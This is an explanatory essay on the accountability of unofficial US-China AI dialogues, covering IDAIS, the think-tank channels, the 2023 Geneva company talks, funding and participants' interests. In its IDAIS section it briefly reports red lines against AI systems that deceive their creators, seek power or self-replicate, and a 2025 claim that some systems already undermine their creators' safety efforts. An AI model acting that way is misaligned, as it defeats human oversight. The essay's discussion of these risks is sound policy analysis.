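# Democratic accountability of unofficial AI dialogues with Chinese scientists and officials

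## What are track-two AI dialogues, and why does their accountability matter?

Track-two AI dialogues are unofficial meetings at which scientists, company staff, think-tank experts and former officials from China and the West discuss the risks of artificial intelligence. One round took place in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America, took part and called the discussions "very substantive". In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, an NPR report, she said participants could speak more candidly about sensitive issues, partly because they felt no need to reach a consensus that would become public. No voter or legislature appoints the participants, yet governments have sometimes taken up ideas first raised there.

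### Who attends, and whom a meeting can bind

Diplomats sort talks by "track". Track one means official talks between governments, held by ministers, diplomats and military officers who can commit their government within the limits of its own law (an American president who wants a treaty still needs the Senate). Track two means unofficial talks on public policy between private persons, often scholars, scientists and former officials. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP), which Congress founded to help prevent conflict, describes track two as a meeting of non-governmental people only, who build relationships and work out recommendations that officials may later consider. Participants can commit only themselves, even when they end by publishing a consensus statement in their own names, as the scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) do.

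Track 1.5 dialogues mix the two, with serving officials attending informally alongside private individuals. USIP held two such dialogues in Beijing in the summer of 2013, neither of them on AI. Its president led a delegation that included Stephen Hadley, a former national security adviser, Gary Roughead, a retired admiral and former chief of naval operations, and officials from the Pentagon and the State Department. Officials at these dialogues do not negotiate, so what they say does not commit their government to anything. They can still give the other side a fair idea of what their government might accept, which is a large part of why they are invited.

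A track-two dialogue may or may not serve as a back channel, which is a confidential route for governments to exchange messages outside their normal diplomatic contacts. The term describes how a dialogue is used, regardless of who attends. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, China broke off direct talks between the two militaries. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council, told NPR in a report carried by KPBS that "we" floated ideas in track-two dialogues about the level and topics at which the talks might resume, then took the matter back into formal channels. Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to restart the military dialogue in 2023. The ideas came from a government, and officials decided what to do with the response. Outsiders may be unable to tell such a dialogue from one whose participants bring their own proposals.

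### Authorization, accountability and legality

People who object to track-two dialogues tend to conflate complaints about authorization, accountability and legality. Authorization is permission or a mandate given beforehand by someone entitled to give it. Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct afterwards to others who can judge it and impose consequences. Legality is whether any law forbids the meeting or something done at it. People may confuse legality with authorization partly because the Logan Act, a United States statute of 1799, bars citizens from certain unauthorized dealings with foreign governments.

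Authorization, legality and accountability are separate, and a track-two dialogue can have one without the others. Suppose a retired American general flies to Beijing to discuss AI in nuclear command. If the president asked her to go, but she hands over technical data that export-control law forbids her to share and reports to nobody on her return, her trip was authorized but neither legal nor accountable. If nobody asked her to go and she hands over the same data, but she then publishes her notes and answers for them before a congressional committee that can refer her to prosecutors, she is accountable even though the trip was neither authorized nor legal. The kind of trip that troubles critics of track two is one she makes on her own initiative, sharing nothing restricted and never speaking of it again. It is legal, but critics can object both that nobody chose her and that nobody can question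 her. A mandate would address the first objection but do little about the second, which calls for disclosure and for someone with the power to question her.

### Two views of unelected diplomacy

Critics of track-two dialogues can use participants' own success stories as evidence. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who has joined track-two talks on military AI, credits them with helping to prepare the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. "That was only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level," he said in KPBS's report. If he is right, private individuals spent years exploring with nationals of a rival state what the two governments could say to each other about nuclear weapons, and most citizens heard of it when the two presidents announced the result. Voters can punish a president for a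 bad agreement, but they can do little about an option that was dropped two years earlier in a private discussion among people they couldn't identify. Some participants may also have money at stake. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, wants the US government to draw on AI developers' expertise in official talks while staying aware of the companies' own interests. It is unclear who would keep track of those interests in a private meeting.

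Defenders argue that unofficial dialogues are useful when governments stop talking. The military talks lapsed after 2022, and formal talks on AI lapsed for more than two years after May 2024, while the technology advanced a great deal. Singer argues that a model built in San Francisco or Shenzhen can do catastrophic harm anywhere, so each country has a stake in how the other handles its models. Experts who keep meeting can at least learn where the other side's red lines are. Defenders also say the dialogues take no power from voters, because a government can ignore any proposal it dislikes. Requiring a mandate for every conversation, they argue, would let the politics that stopped the official talks stop the private ones too. Scott Kennedy, whose think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, runs several such dialogues, makes the fairly modest claim in KPBS's report that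 they can buy time and prepare the ground for new engagement, but need some support from both governments and do not make up for a lack of leadership.

The two camps could agree on nearly all of these facts and still disagree about whether a government's later decision to adopt an idea supplies the mandate that its inventors lacked. If officials weigh the idea against real alternatives, it is hard to see what voters have lost. But if it reaches officials as the only draft that experts in both countries will support, those experts have already made much of the choice. The more influence defenders claim for the dialogues, the more they have to answer for. Their claims are also open to challenge, since the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* traces the same nuclear understanding to the official talks of May 2024.

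### The official talks since 2024

Those talks, in Geneva, were the first official US–China dialogue on AI, and they went badly. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, attribute the failure to who attended. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a team of technical experts, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. According to Singer, the Chinese side wanted the United States to lift its export controls, while the Americans had come to discuss the most extreme risks of AI. The two accounts are compatible except on the subject of the meeting, which MacCarthy and Schonander say was military applications.

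Later in 2024, Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was not a formal agreement. The two governments negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, but neither made its restraint depend on the other's. Formal discussion of AI risks then stopped.

The two governments agreed to resume official dialogue in May 2026, when Donald Trump visited Beijing. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that they would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and on 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue". Bessent thought that talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months. On 24 September, China's Commerce Ministry said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under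 the bilateral trade consultation mechanism, during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng chaired it, the Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The AI dialogue is therefore part of the trade negotiations. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander had advised keeping it well apart from export controls and basing it on regular contact between technical specialists.

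During Xi's state visit to Washington the same week, the two governments agreed to establish an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). The White House named the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's foreign ministry said that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement gave no starting date for the incident channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. The channel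 was still not working in mid-November. Communication ran largely through direct contact between senior officials, according to Reuters' sources in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

It is unclear whether the November round took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but that was a leaders' meeting on the margins of a regional summit. Five days later, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the next dialogue for November, and only UDN gave a specific date, the 27th. As of 4 December 2026, there is no confirmed public report that the session happened. This is some evidence of a delay, because China's Commerce Ministry has been quick to announce comparable meetings. It publicized the September AI dialogue and, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026),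 announced the first meeting of a farm trade working group, held on 23 and 24 November, the day after it ended. But the lack of a report is also consistent with a session that both governments chose to keep quiet.

Official talks can be opaque as well. After Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. No written statement from the meeting included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) compares Bessent's account with the Chinese state agency's, in which Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would draw up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would start, as KJZZ's *Trump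 touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported. Although the president and his Treasury Secretary are fully authorized to hold such talks, Americans have to rely on a television interview to learn what was agreed about military AI.

### What an official channel changes

Through most of 2025 and the first months of 2026, participants in private talks could fairly say that there were no official talks for them to interfere with. Limited official talks have existed since September 2026, and private talks may now affect them.

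Track-two dialogues may prepare the official dialogue. Experts can draft the details still undecided for the incident channel (what counts as an incident, what to disclose) before officials take them up. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called in May for communication mechanisms for AI incidents and for joint or parallel exercises, though nothing public shows that her proposal led to the September announcement. Ideas can also pass from the government to the private organizers. Beran, now the incoming president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several track-two dialogues, said before the September summit that the committee was considering how to use whatever the two presidents said as a starting point for its next meeting. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent set out the aims of the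 official dialogue in a speech to the same committee on 10 November.

Private talks may instead supplement the official ones by covering what those leave out. MacCarthy and Schonander want export controls and Chinese access to American models kept off the official agenda, but people will presumably keep discussing both elsewhere. China's foreign ministry seems comfortable with track-two talks, though the evidence is thin. Its spokesperson said on 28 September that China would keep up exchanges through the intergovernmental dialogue "and other channels" (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). He did not say which channels he meant, and he had just named the United Nations as the main one for global AI governance.

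The harder case is a private talk that contradicts the official position. Singer thinks the United States should refuse any "chips for safety" bargain, in which it would ease its chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. If a well-connected American hinted in a private meeting that such a bargain was possible, the Chinese participants would have two American positions to report home, and their government would have a reason to hold out for the better one. A private person can therefore weaken American negotiators without having any authority to bind the United States.

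It can be hard to tell when a private participant is at odds with official policy, because the policy changes. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. An American who argued for joint guardrails in a private meeting that month was at odds with the president, but by late November the same argument was close to his stated policy. An official channel should at least give private participants someone to report their discussions to. It is less clear whether anyone in government is listening. Some participants told NPR, according to KPBS's report, that the Trump administration engages less with the dialogues than earlier administrations did.

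## Which dialogues exist, and what do they disclose?

Nobody seems to keep a full list of the dialogues. According to a syndicated column published in Jewish World Review in September 2026, Chinese and Western groups had held a dozen track 1.5 and track-two discussions of AI since 2023. That figure is probably too low. There were four IDAIS meetings, two meetings in Geneva that Western AI companies attended, and at least five others held in Thailand, Shanghai and Beijing or by video. Those eleven don't include any round of the dialogue that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has run with Tsinghua University for seven years.

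How much outsiders can learn about a meeting seems to depend mostly on its organizers' goals. Scientists who hope to change governments' minds publish a signed text. Organizers who want to give officials or companies a place to try out ideas publish much less, and the public learned of the Geneva company talks only from a newspaper.

### IDAIS and its four statements

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the easiest to follow. Four computer scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, runs the series. Participants met four times between October 2023 and July 2025 and issued a consensus statement each time.

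The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, places it at Bletchley Park, probably confusing it with the AI Safety Summit that the British government held there shortly afterwards. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU, gives the date as 18–20 October, while *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, a page by the research non-profit FAR.AI, gives 31 October. The later date may be when the statement came out. Its signatories called coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance "critical" and urged policies to prevent unacceptable risks from advanced AI.

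In Beijing, on 10 and 11 March 2024, the group proposed red lines for AI developers. Developers should not build systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators, or systems that enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. The signatories also proposed measures to prevent anyone from crossing these lines. The column in Jewish World Review describes self-improvement as a source of new alarm in September 2026.

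The Venice statement of September 2024 goes much further into what states should do. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) recommends that each state set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents, and that these authorities prepare a global contingency plan together. An international body would bring them together and ensure that every state adopted a minimum set of measures: model registration, disclosure, and "tripwires" (preset danger signs that trigger a response). States could enforce the rules by making access to their markets depend on compliance. In the longer run, the signatories wanted an international regime that could prevent the development of models that pose a risk of global catastrophe.

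Developers would have to show their national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. The signatories thought testing was too coarse to guarantee safety, so a developer whose model passed an agreed capability threshold would need a "safety case", a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Auditors would get access to the developer's staff, systems and records, and monitoring would continue after release. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further. The signatories also suggested that AI engineers should owe the public a personal duty like that of doctors and lawyers.

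Most of this would need legislation in a democracy, and the market-access rule would probably need a treaty or a trade law. But AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, lists the statement as "enacted" by a multinational initiative, which could mislead readers.

There are also two versions of the Venice text. Both call for global funds for independent research on safety and verification (methods a state could use to check what a developer or another state claims about its AI), which would presumably support people in the signatories' own field. In AGORA's copy, the funds should grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. Gardels, who co-founded the institute that hosted the meeting, printed a version with a target of a third. His version also asks for a safety case that demonstrates a low probability of harm, but doesn't mention convincing the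 scientific community. One of the two is presumably an earlier draft. The difference in funding targets is large, because only the target of a third is specific enough for a finance ministry to work out the cost.

The latest statement came from a meeting in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, which the Safe AI Forum hosted with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The organizers list no later meeting. The participants mainly discussed deception and loss of control. They called for mandatory safety evaluations and monitoring of advanced models, global red lines with compliance that an international body could help verify, and research into systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from an AI safety organization whose chief executive signed the statement, points out that earlier statements placed most of the risk in the future,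 whereas the Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems already show the ability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety efforts.

IDAIS participants publish statements and also meet policymakers. In Beijing they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, and the organizers report that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". In Venice a group of policymakers joined them on the second day. In Shanghai they again presented the statement to senior Chinese officials. The organizers haven't named the officials at the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, so readers know what was proposed but not who heard it or what they replied.

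Concordia AI gives more detail about one participant, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. He met Chen Jining, who heads the Communist Party in Shanghai and sits on its Politburo, and later Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. Yao also attended the meeting with Chen, as did Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Craig Mundie, an adviser to Microsoft. But Concordia AI notes that the official summaries do not specify which risks they discussed.

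IDAIS is also slightly less unofficial than its reputation suggests. The Venice signatories included two people who hold public posts in Singapore: an assistant chief executive of the media and telecommunications regulator and the head of the AI safety institute. Their participation brought the meeting close to track 1.5.

### The think-tank channels

Brookings and Tsinghua hold a dialogue on AI and national security. Two former American officials, R. David Edelman and Ryan Hass, described the dialogue in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded at a United Nations conference. Edelman had just appeared on stage there with his Chinese counterpart, Xiao Qian. The participants look for ways to keep AI from causing an unintended conflict, and both sides worry that non-state actors might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Hass said progress had been uneven and some rounds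 seemed to achieve nothing.

Edelman defended the dialogue by saying that officials have no time for a 100-hour discussion or a 50-page study of every question, so they depend on outsiders to scope out the options. He said outsiders can do this safely because governments have "total deniability". He compared this to a United Nations group of governmental experts on cybersecurity, whose conclusions states are also free to ignore. But governments put forward the members of that group, which weakens the comparison. If an official can deny any connection with an idea, a voter who later sees it in a policy will also have trouble finding out where it came from.

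The fullest record of any think-tank channel is the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). The committee and the China-U.S. Green Fund held the eighth round of this dialogue in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025. The discussions were off the record, but the organizers published a nine-page agreement with recommendations and a list of delegates for each side.

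On AI, the delegates recommended that neither country launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centers or critical infrastructure. They wanted the two governments to promote safety red lines at the United Nations and to open official talks on AI safety. They thought those talks should aim for testing methods that work across both systems, which would be more realistic in the near term than uniform standards. Part of the difficulty is that the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so it doesn't match what Americans mean by "AI security". The delegates also proposed that leading AI companies and safety experts hold a separate high-level dialogue on loss of control, "not subject to bilateral pressures".

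The delegates' advice went well beyond safety. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted to keep export controls out of the official AI dialogue, but the delegates recommended replacing broad restrictions on advanced chips with permits for uses unrelated to national security. They also wanted a process for removing companies from control lists. An American voter could reasonably regard these proposals as trade policy. The delegates also asked for more track-two dialogues and agreed that these should have formal links to official talks. They concluded that experts in both countries could find agreement where officials had failed to under "short-term political pressure," some of which presumably comes from voters.

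Because the text and the names are public, critics can quote these passages and ask the delegates about them, but the record has gaps. The list describes Dennis Blair, who led the American delegation, as a visiting professor at the University of North Carolina and omits that he was once US director of national intelligence. Five of the eight Americans came from investment, insurance, consulting or an industry association. The text is dated October but refers to a TikTok deal that came after the meeting, so someone edited it later, and readers can't tell which passages the delegates discussed in Beijing.

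The same committee disclosed less about its security talks earlier that month. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *NCUSCR Conducts U.S.-China Strategic Security Dialogue and Meetings with Senior Chinese Officials* (2025), former officials and experts met in Guizhou from 20 to 22 October, for the 15th year running, to discuss crisis prevention and ways to manage competition. The committee described the dialogue's aims in general terms. The contrast shows that an organizer chooses how much to disclose about each meeting, though it may naturally say less about a military crisis than about data standards.

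Other organizers name participants from only one side, or name only the hosts. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA) led the Chinese side of a video meeting on 28 February 2025. CPIFA's *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2025) names members of its delegation, including Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington. In Shanghai that July, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and research centers at Oxford and Tsinghua held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. They applied the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they heard but may not reveal who said it or who attended, so Concordia AI named the hosts but gave only the participants' continents.

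A government can also convene scientists openly. Singapore organized an international exchange on AI safety in May 2026, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) names people from Huawei, Fudan University and Zhejiang University. Chinese scientists evidently don't always need anonymity to take part, at least when the subject is research priorities and a third country is hosting.

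### Channels closer to officials

On 25 August 2026 the Asia Society, an American non-profit, and the International Department of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee held the third round of their track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing. The first two rounds were in 2023 and June 2024. About 40 people took part, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. It listed officials from Chinese government departments and local governments, scholars, and figures from American "strategic and business circles", including John L. Thornton, co-chair of the Asia Society's board. It named no serving American officials. If none attended, the dialogue was track 1.5 for China but closer to track two for the United States.

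AI was one subject among several. The theme was "constructive strategic stability", and Liu Haixing, who heads the International Department, listed trade, public health, agriculture and tourism as fields for more cooperation, but not AI. The evidence that the participants discussed AI comes from the state broadcaster CCTV. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) also relies on CCTV, so it isn't independent confirmation. The day before the dialogue, the American delegates met Wang Huning, one of China's most senior leaders. Global Times, citing the state news agency Xinhua, reported that they agreed on the need to guard against risks such as those from AI. Americans therefore have to start with Chinese state media to learn what the delegates told Wang.

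US and Chinese experts met in Thailand in May 2024 to discuss military AI, at about the time of the first official talks in Geneva. Most public information about the meeting comes from DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, which drew on interviews with Jack Shanahan, the retired general, and an anonymous former senior US official. Both asked the outlet to hold the story until the meeting ended, to "protect the process". The story does not name the organizer.

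The series began discussing AI in about 2018. By 2020 the participants were working on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. Shanahan said the two sides misunderstood each other for a while because they defined such weapons differently. They also ran exercises with fictional countries. In one, an algorithm failure caused one country's weapon to kill another country's pilot, and the players realized that in a tense moment nobody would believe it was an accident. The American participants then worked on standards for testing military AI and for investigating accidents, which they hoped to finalize in Thailand. They planned to address generative AI and its use in chemical and biological weapons next.

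These participants met officials from the Pentagon's policy and emerging-technology offices before the trip and planned to report back afterwards. The executive branch therefore has a good view of the talks, but the public has only what two participants chose to tell a reporter. Even the type of meeting is uncertain. The anonymous participant recalled a remark, possibly a joke, by "a Chinese official" at an earlier session. If "official" was meant literally, a serving official attended and that session was track 1.5, but the participant may have used the word loosely for a former official.

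### The Geneva company talks of 2023

In July and October 2023, staff from the American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere, along with scientists and policy specialists, met Chinese experts in Geneva. The Chinese side included people from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organization that works mainly in the Middle East and North Africa, convened both meetings. Its founder, Salman Shaikh, said the aim was to bring key American and Chinese actors together and underline the risks and opportunities of AI models widely used around the world.

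The Financial Times revealed the talks on 11 January 2024, nearly six months after the first meeting, citing several people with direct knowledge of them. Other outlets relayed the story but differed on the governments' role, the point that matters most for accountability. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* reported that the organizers briefed White House, British and Chinese officials before the meetings. Cohen (2024), in *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy*, wrote only that the White House was aware of the planning. Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging with Chinese* (2024) reported that the talks "received support" from all three governments.

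All three outlets trace their version to one unnamed attendee, whom Il Sole 24 Ore and Cohen call a "negotiator", although the attendee had no mandate to negotiate. The cautious reading is that the governments knew about the talks in advance and did not stop them. Saying that they supported the talks would imply something closer to authorization, and a paraphrase of an anonymous source is slim evidence for that. The Chinese embassy in London told the Financial Times that China supports efforts to discuss AI governance, a general position that neither confirms nor denies a role in these meetings. None of the three outlets mentions any notice to Congress or to the government of Canada, where Cohere is based.

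Some accounts are also misleading about who attended. Il Sole 24 Ore's headline describes a meeting between American and Chinese companies, but The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* reported that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu stayed away. Firstpost said the same and added that Google DeepMind had received a briefing but did not attend. Western companies were therefore talking to Chinese academics and state-backed institutions, not to the largest Chinese developers. Any understanding on how to build models safely would have had to reach those developers some other way.

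The agenda included misinformation, threats to social cohesion and investment in safety research. The participants also explored technical cooperation and policy proposals, and planned further meetings on how to align AI systems with each society's laws and norms. One attendee told the Financial Times that international standards on AI safety were impossible without agreement among "this set of actors", and that if they did agree, it would be much easier to "bring the others along". That ambition to set terms that others would then join goes well beyond an exchange of views. The companies were also dealing publicly with the US government. Cohen notes that OpenAI and Anthropic made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, the month of the first Geneva meeting.

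After the story was published, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Tsinghua declined to comment on their role in the talks, according to Firstpost. Shaikh's statement of the talks' purpose is the only on-the-record explanation from anyone involved.

### What organizers make public

Journalists supplied most of the facts about Geneva and Thailand. The table covers only what organizers themselves have made public, including the International Department's release on the August dialogue, which Global Times relayed.

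| Dialogue | Participants | Funders | Agenda | Results | Contacts with governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | Signatories and their posts | No corporate AI lab money; donor list not found | Main topics | Full statements in English and Chinese | Meetings with senior Chinese officials, unnamed |
| Brookings–Tsinghua | A few names; full list not found | Not found for this dialogue | Broad themes | Not found | Not found, beyond general remarks |
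| National Committee, digital economy | Both delegations | Not found | Subjects of each session | Full agreement | Recommendations to both governments; meetings not found |
| Asia Society–International Department | Approximate number and a few names | Not found | Theme | Not found | Chinese officials took part |
| Thailand, May 2024 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Geneva company talks, 2023 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

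The published IDAIS statements and the National Committee's agreement contain what participants could agree on but omit the proposals they dropped and the names of those who objected. A legislator could use these texts to question the signatories about their conclusions but would learn little about how they reached them.

Funding is the least visible part of what the dialogues disclose. IDAIS's funding is the most visible, although readers have to look to its funders for the amounts. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, with the second grant listed under a heading that includes "Democracy, Rights, and Governance". Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum*, a third-party compilation, lists two grants totaling $1,167,513 from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, for the forum's AI policy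 work in general. According to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), the forum began as a project under FAR.AI's financial sponsorship and announced its independence in May 2025, so tracing the money behind the early meetings would also require looking at FAR.AI's accounts.

The forum refuses money from AI companies, which addresses an obvious worry about IDAIS. Nobody has offered a similar assurance about the Geneva talks. Cohen, Il Sole 24 Ore and Firstpost do not say who paid the Shaikh Group, which matters because the Western participants included three companies that sell AI models.

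## Whom do the participants on each side represent?

Participants in a track-two dialogue formally represent only themselves, but they have ties to employers, clients and funders, and they sometimes bring questions from a government. The other side listens with those ties in mind.

### How people get into the room

There is little evidence about how organizers choose whom to invite. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) is meant to help organizers make such meetings as effective as possible at reducing large-scale risks from advanced AI. An organizer with that goal has good reason to invite people who take the risks seriously and have some influence at home, and little reason to look for a cross-section of the public. This is an inference from the goal, since organizers seldom explain whom they left out.

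Funders decide which dialogues can happen. According to Brookings' 2024 article *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation paid for the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings, which took place in neutral countries. The Berggruen Institute also hosted the IDAIS meeting in Venice, so one private institution has supported two of the best-known dialogues. No public evidence shows that either funder influenced who attended.

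Chinese institutions may also need their government's permission. The Hoover Institution reported in the late 2010s that Chinese universities and think tanks had to get central-level approval before hosting foreign participants, and that officials vetted both the topics and the foreigners. If that still holds, Beijing has some control over which Americans, as well as which Chinese, attend meetings in China. In a proposal to the country's top political advisory body, Jia Qingguo, a Chinese international-relations scholar, complained about slow approvals. He said in the South China Morning Post's *China's restrictions on overseas academic exchanges 'could harm policy'* that some Chinese experts had missed conferences because permission came too late. He accepted that politically sensitive exchanges needed some control but wanted think tanks and institutes to approve international conferences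 themselves.

These accounts describe general rules. No published record shows officials reviewing the guest list of a particular AI dialogue, but it is fairly safe to infer that they did so for IDAIS in Beijing and Shanghai, because senior officials met the participants there.

### Western scientists and company staff

Academic scientists know what AI systems can do and where the tests for them fail, and they can explain technical problems that few diplomats could. At a forum in Shanghai in July 2024, for example, Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, explained how easily attackers can defeat existing safety methods, according to Concordia AI (2024).

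The scientists' most obvious interest is funding for their own field, which the Venice statement also sought. At the same forum, Yoshua Bengio called for investment in AI that is safe by design. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua suggested that 10% of AI research and development should go to safety and security, and Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University supported one third. Scientists from both countries would gain from the same recommendation, so neither side has much reason to challenge it. They may well be right about the amount, but a government should get a second opinion from people who would not benefit from the funding.

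Scholars who study China also have an interest in keeping their access to the country. All but one of the American think-tank researchers interviewed for a Hoover Institution study (2019) traveled to China for work, including for track-two and track 1.5 dialogues. Scholars who need a visa every year may hesitate to offend their hosts, but this is a guess about incentives, and it would be unfair to assume it of any particular scholar.

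Unlike most outsiders, company employees have seen how their models behave before release. On Brookings' podcast, R. David Edelman of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue argued for including them in such talks. He said AI is fundamentally a private-sector invention, with a lot of help from academia, so no state has a monopoly on it.

Participants from industry work for companies that have money at stake in the rules. A limit on releasing model weights (the files that let anyone run a model) would hurt some companies and help their competitors. At the Shanghai forum, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, argued that transparency helps safety by improving datasets and allowing scientific review. People with no stake in the business make the same argument, so it shouldn't be dismissed because of her job, but her employer's interest is a reason to include someone from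 outside the industry in the discussion.

Company staff may also bring different views of catastrophic risk to the two delegations. Senior figures at several American AI companies have repeatedly said that AI might pose catastrophic risks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Topics for track IIs* found fewer such statements from leaders of Chinese companies, apart from some who signed the IDAIS statement in Beijing and a few others. Western company staff who describe catastrophic risk as an industry-wide worry may therefore be overstating how far their Chinese competitors share it.

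### Former officials and the Kissinger case

Former officials know how governments make decisions and what a president could plausibly accept. Some also ask questions on behalf of the government they left. In November 2023, about a week before Biden met Xi in California, half a dozen senior retired American officers met retired Chinese officers in Beijing. The Americans included a former NATO commander and a former director of the National Security Agency. The Wire China reported that Pentagon and White House officials had asked them to probe Chinese intentions, which made their role closer to that of envoys than private citizens.

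Many former officials also have clients. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, co-chaired the first high-level US–China track-two dialogue in October 2009 with Tang Jiaxuan, a former Chinese state councilor, according to *Navigating Sino-U.S. relations beyond diplomacy* in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review. Kissinger had run the consulting firm Kissinger Associates since 1982. Isaac Stone Fish, a journalist critical of the Communist Party's influence abroad, accuses him of opening doors in China for American companies while dampening criticism of the Party among his many contacts.

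Kissinger had worked to open relations with Beijing a decade before the firm existed, so its income can't explain where his views came from. It could explain why he might keep a criticism to himself, but that is much harder to establish. His conflicts of interest did become an issue when President George W. Bush appointed him to lead the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001. He soon resigned, citing the difficulty of resolving concerns about them, according to Quartz's *At 93, Henry Kissinger is still doing deals and courting controversy*. The public commission required him to address the question, but a private dialogue has no comparable rule unless its organizers write one.

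Kissinger was unusual mainly for his fame. The New Republic's *The Bad Thing Henry Kissinger Did That You Don't Even Know About* recounts joining a Washington think tank in 2008 and noticing that several senior colleagues, many of them former officials who hoped to return to government, also advised consultancies with large corporate and international clients. Such people are natural candidates for track two dialogues.

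The Chinese government also prefers some American visitors to others. When Kissinger visited Beijing in 2023, Xi said he hoped Kissinger and other Americans "of insight" would help bring relations back on track, according to The San Juan Daily Star. Wang Yi, China's top foreign-affairs official, said American policy needed "Kissinger-style diplomatic wisdom". Other Americans who want meetings at that level can presumably infer what kind of visitor Beijing prefers.

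### Philanthropists and the Schmidt case

Philanthropic funders provide money and staff, and can get busy people to answer an invitation. Eric Schmidt has done this while also being a participant, an investor and a government adviser. He has funded people and projects on US–China technology policy, inside and outside government, through his philanthropic venture Schmidt Futures, according to The Wire China's *The Bridge Builder* (2022).

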